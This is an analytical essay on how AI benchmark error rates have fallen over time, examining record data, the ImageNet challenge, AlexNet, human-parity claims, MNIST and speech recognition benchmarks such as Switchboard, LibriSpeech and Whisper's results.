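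On three of the measures, progress had sped up since 2023. The best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for models trained to reason step by step and one for the rest, but several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. On the fourth measure, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch AI also corrected for a problem with any chart of records, which is that more frequent model releases add points to the recent part of the chart and can make progress look faster.

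### Too few records, and records that can only improve

Most benchmarks don't have enough results for a comparison like that. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 image and language benchmarks, using results from Papers With Code, a website that collected scores from published papers. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates.

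The website also missed many records. To estimate how many, Ott and colleagues picked 20 benchmarks at random and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They read a sample of 365 and found 14 that had set a record, which implies about 291 in the whole collection. Papers With Code had 95, or about a third. Since the estimate rests on 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anything from a fifth to nearly 60%. A missing record merges two small steps into a larger one and lengthens the flat stretch before it, so gaps in the data can make a smooth decline look jumpy. (Papers With Code closed in July 2025, according to Coursera, an online course provider, but its data are still public.)

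Records also improve through luck. Suppose ten teams build systems that would each have a 10% error rate in the long run, and test them on the same 1,000 items. If the systems make their mistakes independently, the lowest error rate among the ten will be about 8.5% on average. With a hundred teams, it will be about 7.6%, nearly a quarter below 10%, even though no system is better than the others. Real systems tend to fail on the same items, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of teams.

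The dates are a problem too, because they depend on when researchers took an interest. Ott and colleagues point out that a record can stand still because the technology has stalled, because researchers have moved on to something else, or because the benchmark has reached its ceiling. The scores look the same in all three cases. When someone runs a well-known method on a neglected benchmark, the record improves suddenly, and the gain is dated to the test rather than to the method's invention.

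### The shapes of 1,079 score histories

Ott and colleagues sorted score histories by shape, using only those with at least five records spread over at least a year. That left 1,079 histories from 654 benchmarks, because some benchmarks use several scoring rules. A clustering program, which groups similar curves without predefined categories, divided the histories into three groups.

| Shape | Histories | Share |
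| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a late burst | 241 | 22% |

More than a fifth of the histories show a long flat stretch followed by a burst, which one would not expect if steady progress were the rule. An exponential fall in errors gives the largest accuracy gains at the start, so it can't produce that shape. An S-curve can, if the benchmark starts out very hard, and so can jumps. Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on benchmarks is "rather unpredictable".

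The other two groups are much weaker evidence of exponential trends than their names suggest. Before clustering, Ott and colleagues rescaled every history so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest 1, and stretched or compressed it to a standard length. This makes very different benchmarks comparable, but it removes the rate of improvement. A benchmark whose accuracy went from 60% to 98% in five years and one that went from 90.0% to 90.5% in eighteen months can end up as the same curve.

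The rescaling also means that a perfectly steady exponential could land in either of the first two groups. If errors halve $n$ times over the length of a history, the share of the total gain that comes in the first half is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2^{-n/2}}$$

If errors fall at a constant exponential rate and halve once over the period, 59% of the accuracy gain comes in the first half. This is close to the 50% of a straight line and looks like continuous growth. With four halvings the share is 80%, and with six it is 89%, which looks like early saturation. So a faster constant rate of error reduction makes it look more as if progress has stopped.

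### Do the gains shrink from one record to the next?

Another approach is to measure how the size of the gains changes, ignoring the shape of each history. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, first tried this on speedrunning, or finishing video games as fast as possible, which has long and reliable lists of records. They then applied it to 1,552 record improvements on 435 AI benchmarks from Papers With Code. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements, so they fitted all the benchmarks together, with a typical gain size for each one and a common pattern of decline.

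They measured gains in log-odds. If $g_t$ is the gain from the $t$-th improvement on a benchmark, the model is

$$\ln g_t = \alpha + \beta \ln t + \text{noise}$$

or, without the noise, $g_t = At^{\beta}$ with $A = e^{\alpha}$. The exponent $\beta$ controls how quickly gains shrink. If it is 0, every record adds the same amount. Using the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements, and leaving out the last improvement on each, Erdil and Sevilla estimated a mean $\beta$ of −0.573, with a 95% interval from −0.686 to −0.460.

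So the tenth improvement is $10^{-0.573}$, or 0.27, times as large as the first, about a quarter. Adding up the gains gives the total rise in log-odds after $n$ improvements, which is approximately

$$A\,\frac{n^{0.427} - 1}{0.427}$$

because $1 - 0.573 = 0.427$. This grows without limit, so the error rate heads towards zero, but each further record adds less. If the exponent were below −1, the total would approach a fixed limit, and the error rate would get stuck above zero.

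Suppose a benchmark starts at 20% error, the first improvement adds 0.4 to the log-odds, and a new record arrives every year. The error rate is then 3.8% after ten years, 1.7% after twenty and 0.9% after thirty. It takes about four years on average to halve in the first decade, eight in the second and eleven in the third. Because the halving time grows, this is not a steady exponential trend. If records come at an even pace, a steady exponential trend at high accuracy would need $\beta$ to be about 0.

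That makes the result fairly strong evidence against steady exponentials on the typical benchmark, at least up to November 2021, when the data end. Part of the decline may come from how benchmarks start. Their creators often publish a weak first system for comparison, and the first serious attempt beats it by a lot. This would enlarge the early gains and make them a poor guide to the later ones.

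Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each of the 254 benchmarks and tested how well the model predicted it. They compared its predictions with a forecast of no change and with those of a version in which gains shrink by the same proportion at every record.

| Forecast | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No improvement | 24.0% | 16.9% |
| Gains shrink by a fixed proportion | 17.3% | 10.8% |
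| Gains shrink as a power law | 16.9% | 10.6% |

Beating the no-change forecast is not very impressive, because every held-back item was a real improvement and a forecast of zero was bound to be too low. Comparing the two ways of shrinking is more interesting, but the difference between them is 0.4 points or less. Erdil and Sevilla say their data can't settle which is right.

The long-run behaviour depends on that choice. Gains that shrink by a fixed proportion each time add up to a finite total, like 1 + ½ + ¼ + …. In the example above, if the gains shrank this way and matched the power law's first and tenth gains, the error rate would never fall below 1.3%, while under the power law it falls below that level within thirty years. Erdil and Sevilla took their exponent as a sign that systems were still far from the lowest error possible on the benchmarks, but they expected the pattern to change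 as systems got closer to it.

The noise is also large. At any given point in a benchmark's history, the largest gain in the middle 95% is about 54 times the smallest. Roughly one improvement in fifty differs from the model's prediction by a factor of more than seven, so occasional jumps can occur even if the model of the average is correct.

The model depends on the number of records rather than on time, so by itself it gives no yearly rate. For log-odds to rise steadily over time, the number of records would have to grow as elapsed time to the power of 1/0.427, or about 2.3, so it would increase about fivefold whenever elapsed time doubled. Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps between records were roughly constant or slowly lengthening. Those gaps rule out pure luck as the source of the records, because repeated tries at a constant rate with no change in method would make each gap about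 2.7 times as long as the one before.

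## Image recognition

Most benchmarks have too few records to show whether their errors fall exponentially. The ImageNet challenge is an exception because it produced one winning score on 100,000 test photographs every year from 2010 to 2017.

The organisers took their 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs sorted under 21,841 nouns and noun phrases. They modelled the contest on PASCAL VOC, an earlier yearly competition with 20 categories. Each year the teams met at a workshop to compare methods. The contest received 35 entries in 2010, 172 in 2016 and 115 in the final year (Park, Liu and colleagues, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, 2017).

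### The winning error from 2010 to 2017

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Cut since the year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.66% | 43% |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.57% | 46% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 16% |
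| 2017 | Momenta and University of Oxford (SENet) | 2.25% | 25% |

The first five scores come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the others from the official results for 2015, 2016 and 2017. All the scores are for systems trained only on the organisers' photographs.

Over the seven years the winning error fell by a factor of 12.5, an average cut of 30% a year, which halves the error every 23 months. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the eight scores has an $R^2$ of 0.98, as good as METR's fit to its time horizons.

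The yearly cuts are much less regular. Errors would take almost eight years to halve at the 2011 pace but only 13 months at the 2015 pace. Chance in the selection of test photographs can't explain this variation, since with 100,000 of them it would typically change a yearly cut by two points or less.

The series qualifies as steady under Farmer and Lafond's looser definition, in which each year's change is a constant plus a random shock. The shocks have a standard deviation of about 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, and because there are only seven of them, the average rate is very uncertain. A 95% interval for the halving time runs from 1.3 to 3.9 years. The data also fit a fast period followed by a slower one. Errors halved every 17 months from 2011 to 2015 and every three years from 2015 to 2017, though choosing the break after seeing the scores exaggerates the contrast somewhat. An exponential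 therefore summarises these eight years well, but it's hard to call the rate steady.

A second series from the same competition supports this. From 2011, teams could also enter a localisation task, in which the system has to name the object and draw a box around it. The overlap between this box and the true one must cover more than half of their combined area. The winning error fell from 42.5% to 6.2% in six years, an average of 27% a year, which is close to the rate for naming alone. But the yearly cuts were 20%, 13%, 15%, 64%, 15% and 19%. More than half of the total fall on the logarithmic scale came in 2015, when Microsoft won this task too.

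### AlexNet

AlexNet takes its name from Alex Krizhevsky, who built it with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Earlier winners had described each photograph using hand-designed features, such as the directions of edges in small patches, and had trained a fairly simple classifier on those descriptions. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the image in several layers and learns from the training photographs what the filters should respond to. It had 60 million adjustable parameters, and the Toronto team trained it on graphics processors.

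The runner-up in 2012 used the older methods and had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. Without AlexNet, the best result would not have improved that year, although the test was probably a little harder because the organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds. On the same photographs, AlexNet made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up.

How big was this jump compared with earlier progress? AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, treats a jump as a number of years of progress arriving at once. In AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, the researchers tried three scales: the error rate, its logarithm and its reciprocal. If $f$ is the scale and $e$ the winning error, this formula reproduces their results:

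$$\text{years ahead} = \frac{f(e_{2012}) - f(e_{2011})}{f(e_{2011}) - f(e_{2010})} - 1$$

On the logarithmic scale, the error fell by 0.089 in 2011 and by 0.452 in 2012. At the 2011 rate, the 2012 drop would have taken 5.1 years, so AlexNet was about four years ahead. The other scales give three and six years. AI Impacts concluded that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years.

That conclusion rests on very little. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous", since the competition had only run twice before. The rate is just as doubtful as the shape, because the denominator is a single difference of 2.4 points between two winners. Suppose the 2011 winner had scored 27% instead of 25.8%:

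| Scale | Years ahead, actual scores | Years ahead, if 2011 had been 27% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 3 | 8 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 | 10 |
| Reciprocal of the error rate | 6 | 14 |

Changes to the test could easily account for a difference of that size. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories between 2010 and 2011. If the new categories were about four points easier on average, that alone would have lowered the 2011 error by 1.2 points. It therefore seems better not to express the jump as a number of years of progress.

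AlexNet cut the error rate by 9.4 percentage points in 2012, by far the largest drop in the series, so that year stands out on an ordinary graph. As a share of the remaining errors, however, the cuts in 2014 and 2015 were larger. The 2012 result therefore looks more like the start of a period of faster progress than a single jump, although the one earlier cut, of 9%, is limited evidence of how slow progress had been.

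Other teams quickly copied the method. The vast majority of entries in 2013 were convolutional networks, and by 2014 all the top contestants used them. The networks also got deeper. One of the best entries of 2014 had 19 layers, and the 2015 winner, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) presented in *Deep Residual Learning*, had 152. The winning margin on ImageNet shrank from almost 10,000 photographs for AlexNet to 14 in 2015, when Microsoft's error was 3.567% and the runner-up's was 3.581%.

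### When did machines pass people?

The usual human error rate of 5.1% comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of the organisers' paper. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* describes how he labelled the 1,500 test photographs himself. At an average of one a minute, that is about 25 hours of work.

Karpathy's mistakes had more to do with the list of categories than with his eyesight. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute 37% of them to fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, and 24% to not knowing that the right category was on the list. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, which caused none of Karpathy's, and 13% involved photographs with colour or contrast filters. A person who knew the categories better would probably have an error rate below 5.1%. Karpathy's optimistic estimate, which excluded his careless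 mistakes, was about 3%.

People with no practice are at the other end of the range. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), five people took the test with no time limit, and their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%.

| Human baseline | Top-5 error | First year a machine beat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained people (median of five) | 19% | 2012 |
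| Second annotator, with little practice | 12.0% | 2013 |
| Karpathy | 5.1% | 2015 |
| Karpathy's optimistic estimate | about 3% | 2016 |
| Best of two annotators on each photograph | 2.4% | 2017 |

The dates run from 2012 to 2017, and the last two are especially sensitive to small changes in the results. The 2016 winner's error rate was only 0.01 percentage points below 3%, and the 2.4% figure is based on only five mistakes.

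Even the best-known date for machines overtaking humans at image recognition, February 2015, is uncertain. That month, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, Microsoft researchers reported an error of 4.94%, to their knowledge the first published result better than the human figure. But a lead of 0.16 points is well within the sampling error of Karpathy's score, so it shows very little. The 3.57% error that won the competition later that year beat the human figure much more clearly. The February paper also warned that beating one person on this dataset doesn't mean that machine vision is better than human vision in general.

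### Records since 2017

ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017) announced that the 2017 competition would be the last. The organisers then handed the tasks over to Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the benchmark's job as "essentially done" by then.

Researchers kept using the photographs, but they now test on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels anyone can download, and mostly report top-1 accuracy. A few also report top-5, so the series can be roughly continued. OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, a public leaderboard, lists one leading system with a top-5 error of 2.0% in June 2019 and another with 0.98% in November 2021. Measured from 2.25% in July 2017, the error fell by 17% a year and took 3.6 years to halve, almost twice as long as during the competition. This comparison favours the later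 systems, because they were trained on large collections of extra photographs and the 2017 winner was not.

Top-1 errors fell more slowly. The best score on the leaderboard rose from 86.4% in June 2019 to 91.0% in May 2022, which cuts the error by 13% a year, the same pace as in the AI Index's ten-year comparison. Most of the gain came before the end of 2021, when the record was already 90.9%. (OpenCodePapers seems to date each score by the first version of its paper, so some of the scores are newer than they look.)

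The 91.0% belongs to *CoCa* (2022), a Google system with 2.1 billion parameters. It was still first on another leaderboard, Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), at its last update in May 2026. Both lists may be incomplete, and Google researchers apparently reached 91.1% in February 2023. Even so, the record has risen by at most a tenth of a point in four and a half years. Several newer systems score lower, including one from November 2024 with 89.5%. Wrong labels and a loss of interest in the test probably each explain part of the standstill.

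Much of the progress on this benchmark came from extra data. MaxViT, an image model from 2022, shows how much. OpenCodePapers lists one version of it three times, at the same size and image resolution but with different training photographs:

| Training photographs for MaxViT-B | Top-1 accuracy | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The challenge's own | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| Plus the full ImageNet collection | 88.4% | 11.6% |
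| Plus JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million | 88.8% | 11.2% |

The extra photographs remove up to 16% of the errors without any change to the model's design. That is more than a year of progress at the average pace. The record without extra data, 88.5%, was probably set by a system from February 2022, so it appears not to have improved for about as long as the overall record.

### Twenty years of handwritten digits

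MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has a longer history than ImageNet. The error rate on it took three times as long to halve the second time as the first, which suggests a gradual slowdown, but Constantin's figures at five-year intervals show a different pattern. The test set has 10,000 digits, so each misread digit adds 0.01 percentage points to the error rate.

| Years since 1998 | Best error | Digits wrong | Average yearly cut |
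| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.7% to 0.8% | 70 to 80 | |
| 5 | 0.40% | 40 | about 12% |
| 10 | 0.39% | 39 | 0.5% |
| 15 | 0.23% | 23 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.21% | 21 | 2% |

Errors fell quickly, levelled off, fell quickly again and levelled off again. They fell by an average of about 6% a year over the twenty years, but the rate in each of the four periods was far from that average. The last step is meaningless, because chance alone moves a count of 21 errors by four or five.

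In 2008 it was reasonable to think that accuracy on MNIST had reached its limit, but errors fell by two fifths over the next five years. The standstill on ImageNet since 2022 is therefore weak evidence that scores can't improve further, but it is good evidence against a steady exponential trend, which doesn't allow for pauses that long.

### General models on ImageNet

Many people now use general multimodal models, which take both text and images, to identify what is in a photograph. These models answer in free text instead of choosing from 1,000 categories, so a tester has to decide how to match each answer to a category. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compares asking an open question and finding the closest category name, offering four choices, and putting all 1,000 names in the prompt. Offering four choices inflated the scores.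 With the full list, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave an answer that wasn't on it about 5% of the time, and the researchers replaced such answers with the nearest listed name.

The study used 31,250 validation photographs from 625 categories, leaving out most of the wild animals that only experts can tell apart. It also relabelled these photographs and allowed more than one right answer for each.

| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels |
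| --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-02 (specialised) | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o (general) | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL (general) | 68.7% | 76.7% |

On the original labels, GPT-4o made more than twice as many errors as EVA-02. The new labels removed a quarter of GPT-4o's errors and almost none of EVA-02's, which cut the accuracy gap from 13.7 points to 7.7. For a general model, the choice of labels therefore matters more than several years of progress at the top of the leaderboard, where the record rose 4.6 points in the three years to May 2022.

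The new labels have problems. The annotators could see other models' predictions while they worked, and about 4% of the photographs had no valid category, so any answer to those counted as right. Kisel and colleagues also used an old model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, because they couldn't get reliable access to GPT-5. The best general models of late 2026 may well have closed the gap.

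## Speech recognition

Speech researchers moved to a harder test when scores on the current one became good, whereas the ImageNet challenge kept nearly the same task for eight years. No single curve covers the whole speech record, and the rate of improvement differs from test to test.

### From read sentences to telephone calls

The US defence research agency DARPA paid for many of the early recordings, and NIST, the US standards institute, ran the evaluations. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) lists the tasks in order. The first, Resource Management, had a small vocabulary and a tightly controlled grammar. Next came people reading aloud from the Wall Street Journal, then news broadcasts, and then telephone conversations, which are hard because speakers hesitate, correct themselves and don't plan what they say.

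NIST kept a chart of the results. An early version, *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, starts in 1988 and plots word error rate on a logarithmic axis, so a steady exponential would appear as a straight line. But each test has its own line, and most last only a few years.

A harder test could multiply the error rate without any system getting worse. According to *Learning string edit distance*, the technology of summer 1996 got less than 5% of words wrong on read speech and more than 45% wrong on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that even on speech read aloud in a quiet room, machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people.

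*1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a lowest error rate of 13.5% on news broadcasts, down from 16.2% the year before. That is a 17% reduction, but two years of results can't establish a trend. Results for telephone speech cover a much longer period.

### Switchboard from 1995 to 2021

In the Switchboard recordings, pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists early error rates on Switchboard of 43% in 1995, 19.3% for a Cambridge University system in 2000, and 15.2% for an IBM system in 2004.

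Then progress mostly stopped. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a plateau of around 15% error in the mid-2000s. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cites the speech researcher Roger Moore's 2012 view that errors on conversational speech were approaching a floor somewhere between 20% and 50%.

The standstill may be partly due to a change in what NIST tested. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists the tests in the series from 2002 to 2009. Telephone conversations last appear in autumn 2004, and from 2005 the series covered only meetings. Without a yearly contest on telephone calls, teams had less reason to improve their scores on them.

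Saon and colleagues date the recovery from a 2011 paper showing that deep neural networks were much better than the older statistical models at matching sounds to speech units. Several laboratories soon reached word error rates of 12% to 14%, and IBM reached 8.0% in May 2015. Microsoft and IBM then set four records in eleven months. They also tested their systems on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, who talk more casually than strangers do.

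| Date | Team | Switchboard | CallHome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 14.1% |
| September 2016 | Microsoft | 6.2% | |
| October 2016 (revised February 2017) | Microsoft | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | |
| May 2021 | IBM | 4.3% | 6.8% |

The 6.2% comes from *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016), and the last row from *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021). Taking 2011 as the end of the plateau, the yearly rates on Switchboard are:

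| Period | Word error rate | Average yearly cut | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 to 2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 15% | 4.3 years |
| 2000 to 2004 | 19.3% to 15.2% | 6% | 12 years |
| 2004 to 2011 | about 15% throughout | about 0% | |
| 2011 to 2015 | about 15% to 8.0% | 15% | 4.4 years |
| 2015 to 2017 | 8.0% to 5.1% | 18% | 3.5 years |
| 2017 to 2021 | 5.1% to 4.3% | 4% | 15 years |

The error rate fell tenfold in 26 years, an average of 8.5% a year, which is close to the 8% implied by Felten and colleagues' slope for speech. But errors fell about twice as fast as the average in the late 1990s and from 2011 to 2017, and more slowly the rest of the time. An exponential curve through the first and last scores gives an error rate of 10% in 2011, when the actual rate was about 15%.

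The dates in the table are more reliable than the rates of improvement, because the early scores come from different recordings. One IBM model from 2017 had an error rate of 7.2% on the calls that NIST used in 2000 and 10.1% on those from 2004. If older systems also did worse on the 2004 calls, error rates fell faster before 2004, and more slowly after 2011, than the table suggests.

### The claim of human parity

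In 2015 Saon and colleagues extrapolated from past trends and predicted that machines would match human accuracy on Switchboard within a decade. Microsoft announced 17 months later that it had reached human accuracy.

Until then researchers had usually put human error at 4%, citing Lippmann. The Microsoft team found that Lippmann credits the figure to a "personal communication", so nobody could check how it was measured. They made their own measurement by adding the test calls, without comment, to one week's batch of the recordings that a vendor regularly transcribed for Microsoft. One transcriber typed each recording from scratch, and a second listened and corrected the text. The transcribers heard the same short clips as the machine, with only one speaker in each.

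The vendor's transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for the machine. The Switchboard test has about 21,400 words, so the machine made only about 20 fewer errors there. Microsoft's researchers later described the two Switchboard scores as not statistically different, so it is fair to call the result "parity" but not "better than people".

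IBM's researchers thought that an error rate of 5.9% looked high for professionals. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes a more careful measurement. Three transcribers from the company Appen, chosen for their good past work, transcribed the calls independently, and a senior colleague checked each version. The first pass took an estimated 12 to 14 hours per hour of audio, and the transcribers listened to everything three or four times.

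| | Switchboard | CallHome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's vendor | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's transcriber 1, after checking | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, after checking | 5.2% | 7.6% |

IBM used the second transcriber as its human baseline. This measured about the best a professional can do, while Microsoft had measured what a customer normally gets. IBM's transcribers could also use the rest of the conversation, but the vendor's staff could not.

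The gap on CallHome comes largely from missing words. The vendor's transcripts left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, compared with 20 and 18 times for IBM's best transcriber. People who type quickly tend to skip small words that don't affect the meaning, but each omission counts as a full error in the word error rate.

The date of human parity therefore depends on which team's human baseline one uses. On Switchboard it is October 2016 by Microsoft's baseline and August 2017 by IBM's. On CallHome it is October 2016 by Microsoft's and May 2021 by IBM's. In March 2017 the IBM team called parity on CallHome "a distant dream", and four years later IBM's system matched the 6.8% error rate IBM had measured for humans.

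A more basic problem, which neither baseline addresses, is that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training recordings. Systems learn particular voices, so they do better on these speakers than they would on new ones. The IBM model that had a 7.2% error rate on Switchboard had error rates of 9.6% to 10.7% on four later sets of telephone recordings. A system that matches people on the Switchboard test therefore probably still makes more errors than they do on calls with new speakers.

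### Mistakes in the answer key

Tüske and colleagues wrote that their 4.3% word error rate was "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark". Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, examined whether the reference transcripts contributed to that limit. They hired a linguist to listen to the calls again and correct the transcripts. Most of the corrections involved contractions, because a script supplied with the test had expanded all of them. The transcripts had "I am" even where the speaker had said "I'm".

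Correcting the reference transcripts alone cut the IBM system's error rate from 4.4% to 2.7%. More lenient rules for hesitations and for sounds like "uh-huh" cut it further to 2.3%. Under the same scoring, two human services that promised accurate transcripts had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, about twice the machine's.

About 2.0 points of IBM's 4.3% error rate came from the answer key and the scoring rules. If the same 2.0 points counted against Microsoft's system in 2017, the remaining errors fell from 3.1% to 2.3%, or by 8% a year instead of 4%. On CallHome, where errors had further to fall, IBM's systems improved by 9% a year between March 2017 and May 2021. Progress slowed after 2017, but probably by much less than the Switchboard records suggest.

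Commercial products were well behind the record. Faria and colleagues tested services from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and IBM in early 2022 and found error rates from 4.5% to 9.7%. The 9.7% belonged to an older model in IBM's own product, which made four times as many errors as IBM's research system. (The research system had an advantage, since it received the calls already cut into sentences.)

### LibriSpeech

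Since the mid-2010s the most common test has been LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks read aloud by volunteers. It has a "clean" test and a harder one, "other". *Quantizing Whisper-small* (2025) explains that LibriSpeech's creators ran an older speech recogniser on all the speakers and ranked them from lowest to highest error rate. They chose speakers for the clean test at random from the better half and speakers for the "other" test from the third quarter, so even the harder test leaves out the quarter of speakers with the most errors.

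Machines passed a human baseline on the clean test almost immediately. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) cites a comparison in which crowd workers had an error rate of 5.83% and Deep Speech 2, Baidu's 2015 system, had 5.33%. The machine error rate then fell quickly for about five years and more slowly afterwards.

| Year | System | Error on the clean test | Average yearly cut |
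| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Deep Speech 2 (Baidu) | 5.33% | |
| 2020 | wav2vec 2.0 (Facebook) | 1.8% | 21% |
| 2025 | Samba-ASR (SandLogic) | 1.17% | 9% |

*On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (2025) reports the middle figure, a later measurement of one version of wav2vec 2.0. *Samba-ASR* (2025) reports the last, which appears to be the lowest published. Errors halved every three years before 2020 and every seven years since. Three scores can't show whether the slowdown was sudden, and some of the recent gain may come from scoring programs that tidy the transcripts more thoroughly.

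Researchers still use the test without getting near the record. *Learning New Words from Unlabeled Test Data in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports error rates of 1.77% to 1.91%, about the same as wav2vec 2.0 six years earlier. The paper is about rare words, which hardly affect the overall error rate.

### One model, many error rates

OpenAI released Whisper, a general transcription model, in September 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) reports that the largest version, large-v2, had an error rate of 2.7% on the clean LibriSpeech test and 36.4% on meetings recorded with a distant microphone. On long recordings, its error rate ranged from 3.5% for TED talks to 19.6% for CORAAL, a collection of interviews with speakers of African American English. These differences are far larger than most gains from one record to the next.

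For most people who want something transcribed, Whisper was a bigger advance than wav2vec 2.0, but a chart of LibriSpeech records would omit it because wav2vec 2.0 had already done better on that benchmark, which consists of audiobook recordings. Whisper was more accurate on other kinds of recordings. The version of wav2vec 2.0 with a 1.8% error rate on LibriSpeech got 37.3% of words wrong on company earnings calls and 28.4% wrong on meetings recorded with close microphones. A later Whisper model, large-v3, had error rates of 2.2% on LibriSpeech, 18.2% on the earnings calls and 19.0% on the meetings.

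The size of the gain from one Whisper model to the next depends just as much on the test. All these figures come from *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*:

| Test | large-v2 | large-v3 | Errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.8% | 2.2% | 21% |
| Common Voice (volunteers reading sentences) | 11.3% | 9.9% | 12% |
| Earnings calls | 19.0% | 18.2% | 4% |
| GigaSpeech (audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
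| Meetings, close microphones | 18.6% | 19.0% | none (2% more) |

The releases were about a year apart, so the last column is roughly a yearly rate. The LibriSpeech results alone would suggest that errors were halving every three years, while the results on meetings would suggest that progress had stopped.

Whisper's results can also be compared with an old extrapolation. Grace describes two studies of broadcast news in which the error rate fell by the same amount each time the training data grew by the same factor. Moore calculated in 2003 that, if that trend continued, the error rate would reach zero between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings. Whisper trained on roughly 700,000 hours, according to the AI Index, and its error rates were nowhere near zero even on TED talks. However, 700,000 hours is at the low end of Moore's range, and Whisper's recordings were much more varied than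 broadcast news.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best current source for comparisons is a public leaderboard. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, run each system through the same scripts on 12 collections of recordings, and rank the systems by their average error rate. By 27 March 2026 they had covered 86 systems. Whisper large-v3 dates from November 2023, so it can serve as a starting point for a rough yearly rate:

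| Recordings | Whisper large-v3 | Best system, March 2026 | Average yearly cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short clips in English | 7.44% | 5.42% (Cohere) | 12% |
| Long recordings in English | 11.2% | 7.32% (ElevenLabs) | 16% |
| Short clips in five other European languages | 4.81% | 2.67% (ElevenLabs) | 22% |

Whisper may not have held the record on all three in 2023, in which case the real rates are lower. The German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese recordings are all of people reading aloud, while the English ones include meetings and earnings calls, so the lower error rates for those five languages don't mean that English is harder to transcribe.

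Noise and unfamiliar speakers still cause many errors, at least for smaller systems. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant for people who need help remembering things. Its transcription error was 5.7% on part of LibriSpeech's clean test set, 9.3% with moderate background noise added, 10.0% with echo, and 12.3% on LibriSpeech's "other" test set, which has harder speakers. *Streaming Speech Recognition on a Microcontroller* (2026) compares two small models, which made three to five times as many errors on Common Voice and a similar collection as on LibriSpeech, although speakers in those two collections also read from a text or respond to prompts.

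A system that transcribes meetings should also identify who is speaking. VoxCeleb tests only that ability, so rapid gains on it are not progress in transcription.

Transcribing speech and identifying who said it is much harder than doing either alone. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on videos of up to 30 minutes with as many as 20 speakers, in six languages. Its score counts a correct word as an error if the system attributes it to the wrong speaker. The best model overall was MOSS, a small specialised system, with error rates between 20% and 35% in five of the languages and 84% in Thai. The researchers think the Thai speakers' voices were unusually similar.

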